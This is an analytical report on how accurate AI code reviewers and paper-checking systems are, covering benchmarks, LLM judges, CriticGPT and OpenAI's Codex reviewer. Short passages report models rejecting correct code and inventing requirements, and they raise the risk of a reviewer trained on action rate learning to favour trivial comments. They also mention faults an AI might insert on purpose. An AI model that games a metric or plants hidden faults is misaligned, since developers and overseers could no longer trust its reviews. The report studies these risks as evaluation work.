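PR-Review, which relies on a carefully written prompt, was the best of seven tools in the main comparison on SWR-Bench. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had a precision of 16.65% and a recall of 23.18%. That precision is the 16.7% often quoted for the benchmark's best system, but which system is best depends on the measure. When Zeng and colleagues ran PR-Review with 16 models, GPT-5 had a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it found more of the requested changes (36%), though its precision was lower (14.7%).

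Much of the low precision comes from comments on pull requests that needed no changes. PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 1,320 comments, of which about 220 were correct. The published breakdown implies that around 670 of the comments were on pull requests that needed changes, and a third of those were correct. The other 650 or so were on clean pull requests, where every comment counts as false. The tool therefore made about 1.3 comments per pull request, whether or not it needed changes. If only one pull request in ten needed changes, the same behaviour would give a precision of 3 to 4%.

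Zeng and colleagues inspected 100 of the false positives about how the code behaves. In 48% of them, the tool misinterpreted the surrounding code. In one case, it warned that a line could crash the program if a variable had the wrong type, although the same change had created that variable with the right type. Another 17% treated a change as risky just because it was large, 16% were too vague to act on, and 13% did not account for the project's conventions.

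### Finding a bug that is known to be there

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) relies less on reviewers' opinions. It uses bugs that people later reported and fixed, and traces the faulty lines to the pull request that introduced them. An AI reviewer receives that pull request and has to find the bug. The full set contains 584 pull requests, and the published test used a verified subset of 174 with two models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

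Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the LLM judge and sorted each comment into one of three groups. A "bug hit" identifies the known bug, a "valid suggestion" makes a sound point about something else, and "noise" is wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. CR-Bench combines the counts as follows:

- precision = bug hits / all comments;
- usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / all comments;
- signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / noise.

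| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Precision | Usefulness rate | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 3.56% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, repeated self-correction | 32.8% | 5.10% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 3.51% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated self-correction | 27.6% | 3.19% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

Only 3.56% of GPT-5.2's comments identified a known bug, but the judge called about 80% of its comments valid suggestions and only 16% noise. Precision was bound to be low because GPT-5.2 made about 7.6 comments per pull request and each pull request had only one known bug. With that many comments, even finding all 174 bugs would have given a precision of only about 13%.

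The signal-to-noise ratio restates the usefulness rate, U, as U / (1 − U). This makes differences between high usefulness rates look larger, since an increase from 80% to 90% raises the ratio from 4 to 9.

In the self-correction runs, the model reread and revised its own review several times, with instructions to look for missed bugs. GPT-5.2 found 10 more bugs this way but, judging by the percentages, also produced about 160 more noise comments, or 16 for each extra bug. GPT-5-mini produced about 35 for each extra bug, and more than half of its comments were noise. GPT-5.2's precision rose despite the extra noise, because it made fewer valid suggestions.

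The same team got a different result in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026), which tested four models with three judges. Repeated self-correction raised both the share of bugs found and the usefulness rate for every model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, GPT-5.2's usefulness rate rose from 81.7% to 89.5%, whereas in the first version it had fallen from 83.6% to 66.1%. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. The new prompt still told the model to keep any finding it was unsure about, which should have produced more noise. Until someone explains the difference, the first version is weak evidence that self-correction makes reviews noisier.

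### Correct comments that nobody had made

The gap between 3.56% and 83.6% consists of comments that the judge considered valid but weren't about the known bug. SWR-Bench can also mark valid comments as wrong, because it counts a comment as false if no human reviewer asked for that change. The reviewer may have been in a hurry or thought the point too small to mention. If the bot finds a real bug that the human missed, its measured precision goes down. A more capable bot would find more such bugs, so this scoring could become less fair as models improve.

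It is hard to tell from SWR-Bench how often AI reviewers make correct comments that the human reviewer missed. Its list of reasons for false positives has no category for such comments, but Zeng and colleagues set out to explain why the comments were wrong rather than to test whether they were.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 merged pull requests from 65 projects, and Kumar tested eight models on 100 of them. The judge, GPT-5.2, labeled a comment "confirmed" if it matched one from a human, "plausible" if it was factually right but no human had made it, and "fabricated" if it made a false claim or referred to code that wasn't there. Given only the diff and a short summary, the models found 21 to 31% of the problems that humans had raised. The share of comments labeled fabricated ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B.

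Kumar calls that share a false positive rate, although it is a share of the comments. Plausible comments don't count as false, so the rate also differs from one minus precision as SWR-Bench defines it. A tool could therefore have a precision of 17% on SWR-Bench and a "false positive rate" of 20% on SWE-PRBench.

Kumar also describes the models as far below human experts, but had no human results to compare them with. A second human reviewer would also miss some of the first reviewer's points and raise others, so recall against one person's comments partly measures agreement with that person.

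Someone still has to decide which of the extra comments are valid, and the second version of CR-Bench shows how unreliable that decision is. Its three judges rated the same comments from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of them useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 36.6%. Pereira and colleagues also tried three versions of the judge's instructions on GPT-5.2's comments, and the share rated useful ranged from 15.4% to 99.1% across the nine combinations of judge and instructions.

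In the main version of the instructions, the judge was to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, which helps explain the high scores. But with two of the three judges, a version meant to be lenient gave lower scores than the strict one, so the effect of the wording is hard to predict.

Developers also disagreed about how to classify comments. When three of them sorted 60 comments into the same three groups, each pair agreed on between 48 and 75% of the comments. The judges agreed much more closely on whether a comment had found the known bug. Across the same nine combinations, the share of bugs that GPT-5.2 was judged to have found stayed between 22 and 31%.

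The share of known bugs found is therefore fairly reliable, but overall precision is uncertain. If a share m of the comments match a known problem and a further share v might be valid, the true precision is between m and m + v. For GPT-5.2 on CR-Bench, that range is 3.6% to 83.6%, assuming the judge was right about which comments were noise.

### More context, more agents, more runs

The benchmarks give little support for showing models more of the surrounding code, even if half the false alarms come from misunderstanding it. Kumar tested eight models, giving each the diff and summary, then adding related code, then adding outlines of the tests. All eight scored lower with both additions than with the diff and summary alone, although the additions came to only about 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Kumar suspects that the extra code distracts models from the changed lines. However,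 a program chose what to add, so a better selection might have helped.

Zeng and colleagues also tested an agent that could explore the whole project. Its precision averaged about 9%, the same as a simple prompt containing only the changes and their description. A system in which two agents discussed the code averaged 6%. A third system, which gave the model warnings from a conventional code analyser, averaged under 3% and made more than six false comments per pull request. Du and colleagues had got good results at Tencent by using a model to reject an analyser's warnings, whereas the third system used the warnings as extra material for a review.

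Running the same reviewer several times worked better. Results varied from run to run, and only 27 of the requested changes turned up in all five runs of one model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash merged ten of its own reviews into one, its recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. The reported F1 implies that precision stayed at about 17%, so there were still about five false comments for each correct one. OpenAI instead gave up some recall for higher precision in its own code reviewer.

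### Why vendors report higher figures

Companies that sell review bots often publish much better figures than these. They can do so without making up data, because the result depends heavily on what the test counts.

Benchmarks differ in what they count as a caught bug. A strict test requires the comment to identify the fault and explain why it is wrong. A looser one accepts any comment that points to the right lines, even if it gives the wrong reason. Benchmarks also differ in how hard their bugs are to find. People who plant bugs for a test usually choose ones that a reader can recognise from the code. Microsoft's MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in its test driver. By contrast, every bug in CR-Bench got past the project's own reviewers and was merged, so these bugs are probably harder to spot than average. An AI reviewer that finds a third of them has found bugs that people missed.

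The treatment of unlisted comments affects the results most. An independent judge found 84% of the one-pass GPT-5.2 reviewer's comments useful, but fewer than 4% of them identified the known bug, so a company selling the reviewer and a competitor could truthfully report very different results for it.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. The second version of CR-Bench included Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review bot from Google, and eight reviewers that the researchers had built. The figures below are averages over the three judges.

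| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Rank of 9 | Usefulness rate | Rank of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, repeated self-correction | 33.7% | 1 | 72.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2, repeated self-correction | 33.0% | 2 | 89.8% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 28.9% | 3 | 86.2% | 2 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 8 | 78.0% | 3 |

Google's bot ranked third for useful comments but found fewer known bugs than all but one of the others. A buyer who mainly wants to catch bugs should give more weight to the first column, known bugs found, partly because the judges agreed on it much more closely. That measure still leaves out the effort of checking false comments. Every pull request in CR-Bench contains a known bug, so the test can't show how a bot behaves when there is nothing to find.

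### What happens to bot comments in real projects

Field data come from real code reviews rather than artificial test sets, but they rarely include a judgment of whether each comment was correct. Researchers instead look at how developers responded, which depends on much more than whether the comment was correct.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examines pull requests written by AI coding agents on GitHub. The dataset contains 19,450 review comments on 3,177 pull requests, though the paper gives the first figure as the number of pull requests. The researchers removed pull requests with bots that don't review code, which left 3,109. The main comparison covers the 2,456 of these that had received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer.

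| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% |
| More bots than people | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% |
| As many bots as people | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% |
| More people than bots | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% |

The researchers conclude that bots can't replace human reviewers and that noisy comments contribute to pull requests being abandoned. The table doesn't establish the second point, because a pull request that no person comments on may be one that nobody wants, which would make it less likely to be merged whatever the bot wrote. If noisy bots were leading people to abandon pull requests, the groups with both bots and people should also have low merge rates, but projects merged more than 60% of the pull requests in each of those groups.

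To measure noise, Chowdhury and colleagues took the 98 bot-only pull requests that were closed without merging and searched their comments for keywords about topics such as crashes, security and performance. They counted comments with a keyword as signal. In 60% of the pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments were signal. This doesn't measure precision, because a false warning about a crash counts as signal and a correct remark without a keyword may count as noise. Many of the pull requests also had only a few comments, so a single comment could change the score a lot. Without the same analysis of merged pull requests, it is unclear whether the abandoned ones had noisier reviews.

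They also cite a large study in which developers acted on 60% of comments from people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from bots. This is better evidence that developers get little use from the bots, though some of the ignored comments may have been right. Developers may also feel more obliged to answer a colleague.

Qodo, which sells a review bot, reported that 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was switched on. This claim prompted the research, but it has the same weakness, since the lack of comments could mean either that the bot had already found every problem or that people had stopped looking.

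### Rejecting correct code

A more controlled way to study false alarms is to give a model code that is known to be correct. Jin and Chen (2026) did this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, using more than 700 small programming exercises from the collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each exercise came with a description of what the program should do, a correct solution and a buggy one. Five models had to say, without running the code, whether each solution met the description.

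Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive result, so they call the rejection of correct code a false negative. In this report, it is a false positive. The table shows how often each model rejected correct code on HumanEval and MBPP under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

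| Model | HumanEval: yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 36% | 74% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 59% | 56% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 75% | 92% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 61% | 48% | 74% |

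Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for an explanation had mixed effects, and it made Mistral Small less likely to reject correct code. When asked for both an explanation and a fix, every model rejected more correct programs than it did with the simple prompt, on QuixBugs and on the two sets shown.

On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs with the simple prompt and almost none with the longer ones. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, about 14 more false alarms for each extra buggy program caught. A developer who trusts a false alarm may change code that was already correct.

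With the simple prompt on MBPP, where half the programs were buggy, about 73% of GPT-4o's rejections were right. If only 1% of the programs were buggy, under 3% of its rejections would be right at the same error rates.

Reasoning usually makes a model more accurate, but these prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not improve the verdict. Accuracy may have fallen because the request for a fix suggested that there was something to fix. A reviewer that works through the code before giving a verdict could do better. On SWR-Bench, for example, a version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained to reason had an F1 of 16%, compared with 9% for the ordinary version.

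In 48% of their explanations for false rejections, the models claimed that the program's logic was wrong. In another 14%, they added a requirement that wasn't in the description. Some of these cases may reflect a vague description rather than a mistake by the model, because a short exercise can't specify everything. Jin and Chen propose running the original program and the model's "corrected" version on the same tests, so that complaints about code that already works can be dismissed. This applies the lesson from the false OpenSSL finding, but it requires tests that cover the disputed behaviour.

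### Older models, and a reviewer for the Linux kernel

None of these results come from the strongest models available in late 2026. The newest model on SWR-Bench is GPT-5. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overcorrection study used GPT-4o and models of similar age or older. SWE-PRBench tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside several much older models. Even the second version of CR-Bench, published in November 2026, used GPT-5.2 as its strongest reviewer. Curl's reports became much more accurate between 2025 and 2026, so current models may well do better at code review too. However, the bugs in CR-Bench and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. That would make the published scores too high.

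Sashiko, an AI system that reviews patches for the Linux kernel, caught about half the bugs in a test on patches that later needed fixes. CR-Bench used a similar method, but on different code and bugs, so the one-third found there isn't directly comparable. Again, every patch in the test had a bug, so the result doesn't measure false alarms on sound patches.

Those false alarms matter in the dispute among kernel maintainers over whether to make Sashiko's reviews mandatory. Suppose 10 of every 100 patches contain a bug, and a reviewer catches five of those bugs but also raises a false alarm on one in ten of the 90 sound patches. That makes nine false alarms and five real bugs. A contributor could ignore a doubtful comment if the reviews were optional, but if they were mandatory, somebody would have to answer all fourteen comments before the patches went in. Catching five bugs that people might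 have missed could still be worth it for an operating system kernel, but contributors and maintainers would have to do the extra work.

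## OpenAI's critic models and code reviewer: giving up recall for precision

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every pull request in its internal repositories. To keep false alarms down, OpenAI set the reviewer to comment less often and accepted that it would miss some bugs. The company had already faced this trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, an experimental model that helped people find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

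### A critic trained on planted bugs

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and training then favours the kind they preferred. This works badly when an answer contains a mistake that the rater doesn't notice. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a critic to point out such mistakes. It receives a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the parts of the answer that look wrong, and comments on each. The training had four steps:

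1. A contractor edited code from ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The same contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug.
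4. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and the critic learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Planting a bug gives raters something definite to look for. Contractors agreed with one another much more often on whether a critique had found the planted bug than on whether it contained a nitpick, as the judges did on CR-Bench. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse, even on ChatGPT's naturally occurring bugs. But planted bugs aren't typical of ChatGPT's own mistakes, and the critic learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

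### Invented problems and nitpicks

The contractors rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique contained at least one "nitpick" and at least one "fake problem", meaning a bug that didn't exist. In one published example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly flagged that the program checked only how the file's path began, so a folder with a similar name would also pass. In the same critique, it flagged the program for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

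These ratings don't measure precision, because they apply to a whole critique. Suppose each comment independently has a 10% chance of being invented. A critique with two comments then has a 19% chance of containing at least one invented comment, and a critique with five has a 41% chance. The longer critique scores worse even though its comments are just as reliable.

McAleese and colleagues also found a link between finding and inventing bugs. Models that invented bugs more often were more likely to catch the real ones. To choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic, they used a search procedure:

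1. The critic has to quote part of the answer and comment on it. It does this four times, which gives four draft critiques.
2. The reward model scores the drafts and keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of the two in four ways, and the reward model again keeps the best two. After three rounds of this there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 drafts in all.
4. The procedure picks the draft with the highest total of

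reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. OpenAI tried four bonuses, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. The standard version of CriticGPT used the setting that averaged four. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best for training ChatGPT, because repeating the whole training process at each one was too expensive.

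### People, critics and both together

Experienced contractors, with a median of five years of Python, spent about 50 minutes on each human critique. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT or even ordinary ChatGPT, mostly because they made fewer comments. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. On code with planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The margins were smaller on natural bugs:

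| Comparison on natural bugs | First one preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is a modest advantage, since two equally good critiques would each win half the time. The naturally occurring bugs in the test were ones that a person had already noticed, so the test shows little about bugs that people overlook.

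In the teams, the contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, though still more than people working alone, so the contractors were most useful for filtering out false alarms. For the same number of invented problems, the teams were more thorough than any setting of the search procedure.

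Human review doesn't catch a false alarm if the reviewer believes it. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes labelled answers wrongly after reading about an invented bug, which complicates the project's best-known result. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". Where the critic raised a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% similarly poorly.

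If the ratings are taken at face value, a rater needs to check about four flagged answers to find one bad one, compared with about 17 answers that no critic flagged. The flags therefore greatly reduce the checking needed to find a bad answer, even if three in four lead to nothing serious. But some of the 24% may be good answers that raters marked down because a critique was convincing. Having other people rate the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques would have separated the critics' ability to find bad answers from their influence on raters.

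On harder material, an early version of CriticGPT gave contractors no significant help. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, without running either. The code in the main experiments was short, averaging under 400 tokens per answer, and the researchers said the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs was still "quite high".

### A reviewer that can run the code

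OpenAI launched the code reviewer in its programming tool, Codex, in September 2025. Maja Trębacz, who had devised CriticGPT's search procedure, led the work on it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use.

CriticGPT was given one short answer, while the Codex reviewer can search the whole repository and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), run the code and its tests. If a changed function would crash on an empty value, a reviewer with only the diff has to guess whether the function can ever receive one. A reviewer with the repository can look up every place that calls the function, and may be able to trigger the crash.

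Trębacz and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 both abilities made it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, a combination that moving a threshold can't achieve. Further training for code review improved the results again. When experienced engineers rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, they judged fewer of the trained reviewer's comments to be wrong or unimportant.

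The independent benchmarks gave little support for adding context. They are better evidence about adding context to an ordinary model than about OpenAI's reviewer, which could also run code and had special training for the task. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product.

CodeRabbit, a company outside OpenAI that sells a review bot, tested the specially trained model, GPT-5-Codex, in place of GPT-5. GPT-5-Codex made about 32% fewer comments, and its precision per comment was about 35% higher, which implies about 8% fewer correct comments (0.68 × 1.35 = 0.92). If half of GPT-5's comments were right, then for every 100 it made, switching would remove about 28 false comments and 4 correct ones. On 25 difficult pull requests, GPT-5-Codex passed 64% and GPT-5 passed 60%, so few of the lost comments seem to have been about important bugs, though 25 is a small sample.

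### Why OpenAI chose precision

Trębacz and colleagues argue that safeguards often fail because they are so inconvenient that people bypass them. They therefore accepted "modestly reduced recall" to keep developers' trust. They use the break-even rule from the first section to decide whether a comment is worth making, and call their threshold an opinionated guess.

Users can change the balance between precision and recall by instructing the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, to share as many findings as possible, or to do something in between. They can also keep a project's own rules in a file called AGENTS.md.

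OpenAI instead favors recall over precision in the automated checks it uses while training models to write code. These checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they can be oversensitive because no person has to read each warning. False alarms can still do harm, because a model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may start writing overly cautious code. OpenAI therefore treats the training checker and the reviewer that people see as separate problems.

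Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate the effect of the threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain one bug each. On the strict setting, the reviewer finds 40 of the bugs and makes 10 false comments. On the loose setting, it finds 70 and makes 210 false comments. Checking a comment costs $36, as before, and each false comment does another $50 of harm. The last two columns show the value of the bugs found minus all these costs.

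| Setting | Recall | Precision | Net value if a bug costs $200 | Net value if a bug costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 80% | $5,700 | $197,700 |
| Loose | 70% | 25% | −$6,580 | $329,420 |

The loose setting is worse than having no reviewer for the cheap bugs, but better than the strict setting by more than $130,000 for the expensive ones. The two settings are equally good when a bug costs about $609. Going from strict to loose adds 230 comments, of which only 30 (13%) are correct, and at $609 per bug, a 13% chance of being right is just enough to justify a comment.

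Using a single threshold for every kind of bug is therefore wasteful. With these costs, the reviewer should mention a suspected $200 bug only if it is at least 34% likely to be real, but a suspected $5,000 bug even if the chance is only 2%. This requires a reasonable estimate of how serious each bug is, and the findings from Project Glasswing showed how often a model can exaggerate severity. A team can instead set the threshold by where the code runs, for example low for payments and high for a personal notebook.

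### What it means when an author acts on a comment

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. It is tempting to read this "action rate" as precision, but authors ignore some correct comments and act on some false ones. If p is the precision, x the share of correct comments that authors act on and y the share of false ones, then

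action rate = p × x + (1 − p) × y

Very different values of p can therefore give the same 52.7%:

| Correct comments acted on | False comments acted on | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 88% |
| 80% | 10% | 61% |
| 100% | 0% | 53% |
| 90% | 30% | 38% |

A code's author may not act on a correct comment because the problem is trivial, the fix can wait, or the comment looks wrong. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour of investigating that it was right. Authors may also accept a false comment because a harmless change is quicker than arguing. At OpenAI they often have Codex make the change, so accepting is even easier.

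More than 80% of developers' reactions to the code reviewer's comments were positive, but the developers who reacted may not be typical. Trębacz said that even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. A better estimate would come from paying the code's maintainers to investigate a random sample of comments, including ignored ones, as thoroughly as she did.

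Training a reviewer to raise its action rate is also risky. Comments about small, easy fixes are more likely to prompt a change than a warning about a deep flaw that would take a week to repair, so the reviewer could learn to favour trivial comments. Trębacz warned more generally about favouring what is measurable over what matters.

Comparisons between action rates are difficult for the same reasons. Authors acted on 53% of comments on pull requests written by people and 46% of those on pull requests written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on AI-written code, though they admit that the two kinds of pull request may differ. But in another test, on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, the reviewer caught more of the bugs in human-written code, and its recall fell faster on AI-written code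 when it had less computing time. The Codex reviewer and the Codex programmer use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs, and the action rate doesn't reflect bugs that the reviewer doesn't report.

### Does a quiet reviewer miss the dangerous bugs?

One objection to OpenAI's choice is that a strict reviewer may leave out the most dangerous bugs. A setting that reports only critical and certain problems drops any serious bug that is uncertain, as subtle bugs often are. Trębacz and colleagues also want the reviewer to catch faults that an AI system inserted on purpose, which would presumably be hard to spot.

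There is some evidence that greater precision can come with lower recall. Before the search procedure lengthened its critiques, CriticGPT was more precise than ChatGPT but could be less thorough on natural bugs, although it had also had less training. GPT-5, working only from the diff with its default prompt, found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. CodeRabbit's figures suggest that the loss of recall can be small when the model that comments less is also a better model. Qodo, which also sells review tools, reports a similar change in 2026, when GPT-5.6 found about the same share of real problems as GPT-5.5 with fewer false positives. Qodo's announcement includes praise from an OpenAI manager, so this isn't independent evidence either.

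Developers can also easily misread a strict reviewer's silence. Trębacz said that some had begun to treat its approval as proof that code was safe. In the worked example, 10% of pull requests contain a bug. Assuming no pull request gets more than one comment, 6.3% of those without a comment contain a bug on the strict setting and 4.2% on the loose one. OpenAI advises teams to keep their human reviewers.

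OpenAI replies that a reviewer catches nothing if people ignore it. In the example, suppose developers read every comment on the strict setting but only a random share of those on the loose one. The loose setting still finds more bugs if they read more than 57% of its comments, and for the $5,000 bugs it has the higher net value if they read more than 60%. OpenAI's reply is therefore correct if noise makes developers skip about half the comments, but not if they skip only a quarter.

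No published test has compared how much developers read on the two settings. OpenAI's action rate of 52.7% is far above the 0.9% to 19.2% that Chowdhury and colleagues cite for review bots, and not far below the 60% for human reviewers. This fits OpenAI's argument, but OpenAI's staff were judging their own company's product as they used it. And a low action rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since someone who carefully checked every comment from the loose reviewer in the example would act on only a quarter of them. OpenAI also says that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. That would be the most relevant evidence, but OpenAI gives no figure, and the models writing the code were improving too.

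People do tolerate noise when they have asked for it. The developers of storaged (2026), a set of storage tools for Linux, found that a language model stopped after reporting a certain number of problems, so they fixed those and ran it again. They repeated this until a run found almost no real problems and most of the report was false alarms and nitpicks. They could see the yield falling and stop when another run was no longer worth their time. Stenberg was similarly pleased with a list in which 15% of the items led to fixes.

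A programmer who receives automatic comments on every change has no such control, and the number of changes is growing. OpenAI's weekly pull requests have more than doubled since the fourth quarter, according to Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blog posts. If the volume in the worked example doubled, the strict reviewer would make 20 false comments instead of 10. To make only 10 while still finding 80 bugs, it would need 89% precision, up from 80%.

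OpenAI's strict default therefore makes sense for comments that appear on every pull request, but it is a poor choice for code where one missed bug could be disastrous. For that code, a team can run a separate, less strict review and set aside time to check the results. Codex already allows this, since a developer can ask it to review a particular pull request for security vulnerabilities.

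## AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers

An AI system that checks research receives a finished paper, usually as a PDF, and reports errors in its equations, figures, data or reasoning. The task resembles code review, but the findings are harder to verify. OpenAI's code reviewer can run the code it criticises, but most papers contain little that can be run. Checking a finding often takes an expert in the same narrow field, and a false finding that becomes public can damage an author's reputation.

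### Errors that authors have admitted

To test such a system, researchers need papers with known errors. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from a collection of withdrawn papers, with the reasons for withdrawal, and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could spot it from the paper alone. They used only recent papers, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. This left 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. Authors had corrected 59 of the errors and retracted their papers over the other 32.

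A model reads the text and images of a paper and has to list every error with its location. A finding counts as correct only if it points to the place of a listed error and GPT-4.1 judges that it describes the same problem. Every other finding counts as false. These were the four models with the highest recall:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Errors found in at least one of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
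| o3 | 6.1% | 21.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 3.0% | 6.0% | 18.6% |

In a typical run, o3 found about 19 of the listed errors and made nearly 300 other reports, or 3.6 per paper. Most papers had only one listed error, which limits precision, as on CR-Bench. If o3 had found all 91 errors and still made the other reports, its precision would have been about 23%.

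Son and colleagues ran each model eight times and conclude that models rarely found the same errors again. The results for o3 seem more mixed. The paper gives two figures, 21.1% and 18.4%, for the share of errors that o3 found in one run. If o3 had been equally likely to find every error in each run, four runs would have found 56 to 61% of them. They found 38%, so o3 must have found some errors repeatedly and others hardly ever. Extra runs therefore help less than the single-run figures would lead one to expect, and each adds its own false findings.

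Each model's detection rate depended heavily on the type of error. In four runs, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images and under 5% of the errors in equations. Using both models would catch more errors than using either alone.

Users can't easily filter the output by confidence. Reported confidence in the findings was very low for most models, and it had little to do with how often the models succeeded.

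All these models date from early 2025 or before. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) described the technology as good at finding errors in decades-old papers and reference databases. That suggests better recall, but a list of successes doesn't show how many false findings came with them.

### Real errors that nobody had listed

SPOT's precision figures are too low if the models also found real errors that weren't on the list, the same difficulty that affects code-review benchmarks. If v is the share of unlisted findings that are real, o3's true precision is

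6.1% + 93.9% × v

Precision is about 15% if v is 10%, and 53% if v is 50%. The published figure is therefore a minimum. Recall isn't affected, because it depends only on the listed errors.

Son and colleagues treat their list of errors as complete and consider unlisted errors highly unlikely to matter. Their evidence comes from two withdrawn papers, one in mathematics and one in materials science. Experts checked the errors that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported in these papers and found only one real error missing from the list. The materials science paper gave a surface area in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram, which made the value 10,000 times too small.

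Two papers are too few to establish a rate for all 83. The benchmark also lists only errors that led to a correction or retraction, while the prompt asked for every error, so a model that correctly reported a wrong unit or a mislabelled table row would be marked as raising a false alarm. That scoring might suit an editor deciding whether to retract a paper, but an author checking a draft would want to know about the wrong unit.

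### A survey of 2,500 papers

A larger project worked in the opposite order, collecting a model's findings first and then asking people whether they were right. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 over 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. The first pass looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. The second tried to remove false positives and marked mistakes as "potentially substantive" if they could change a paper's results or mislead a typical reader.

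The checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. They divided the papers among themselves, examined all 316 flags and confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%.

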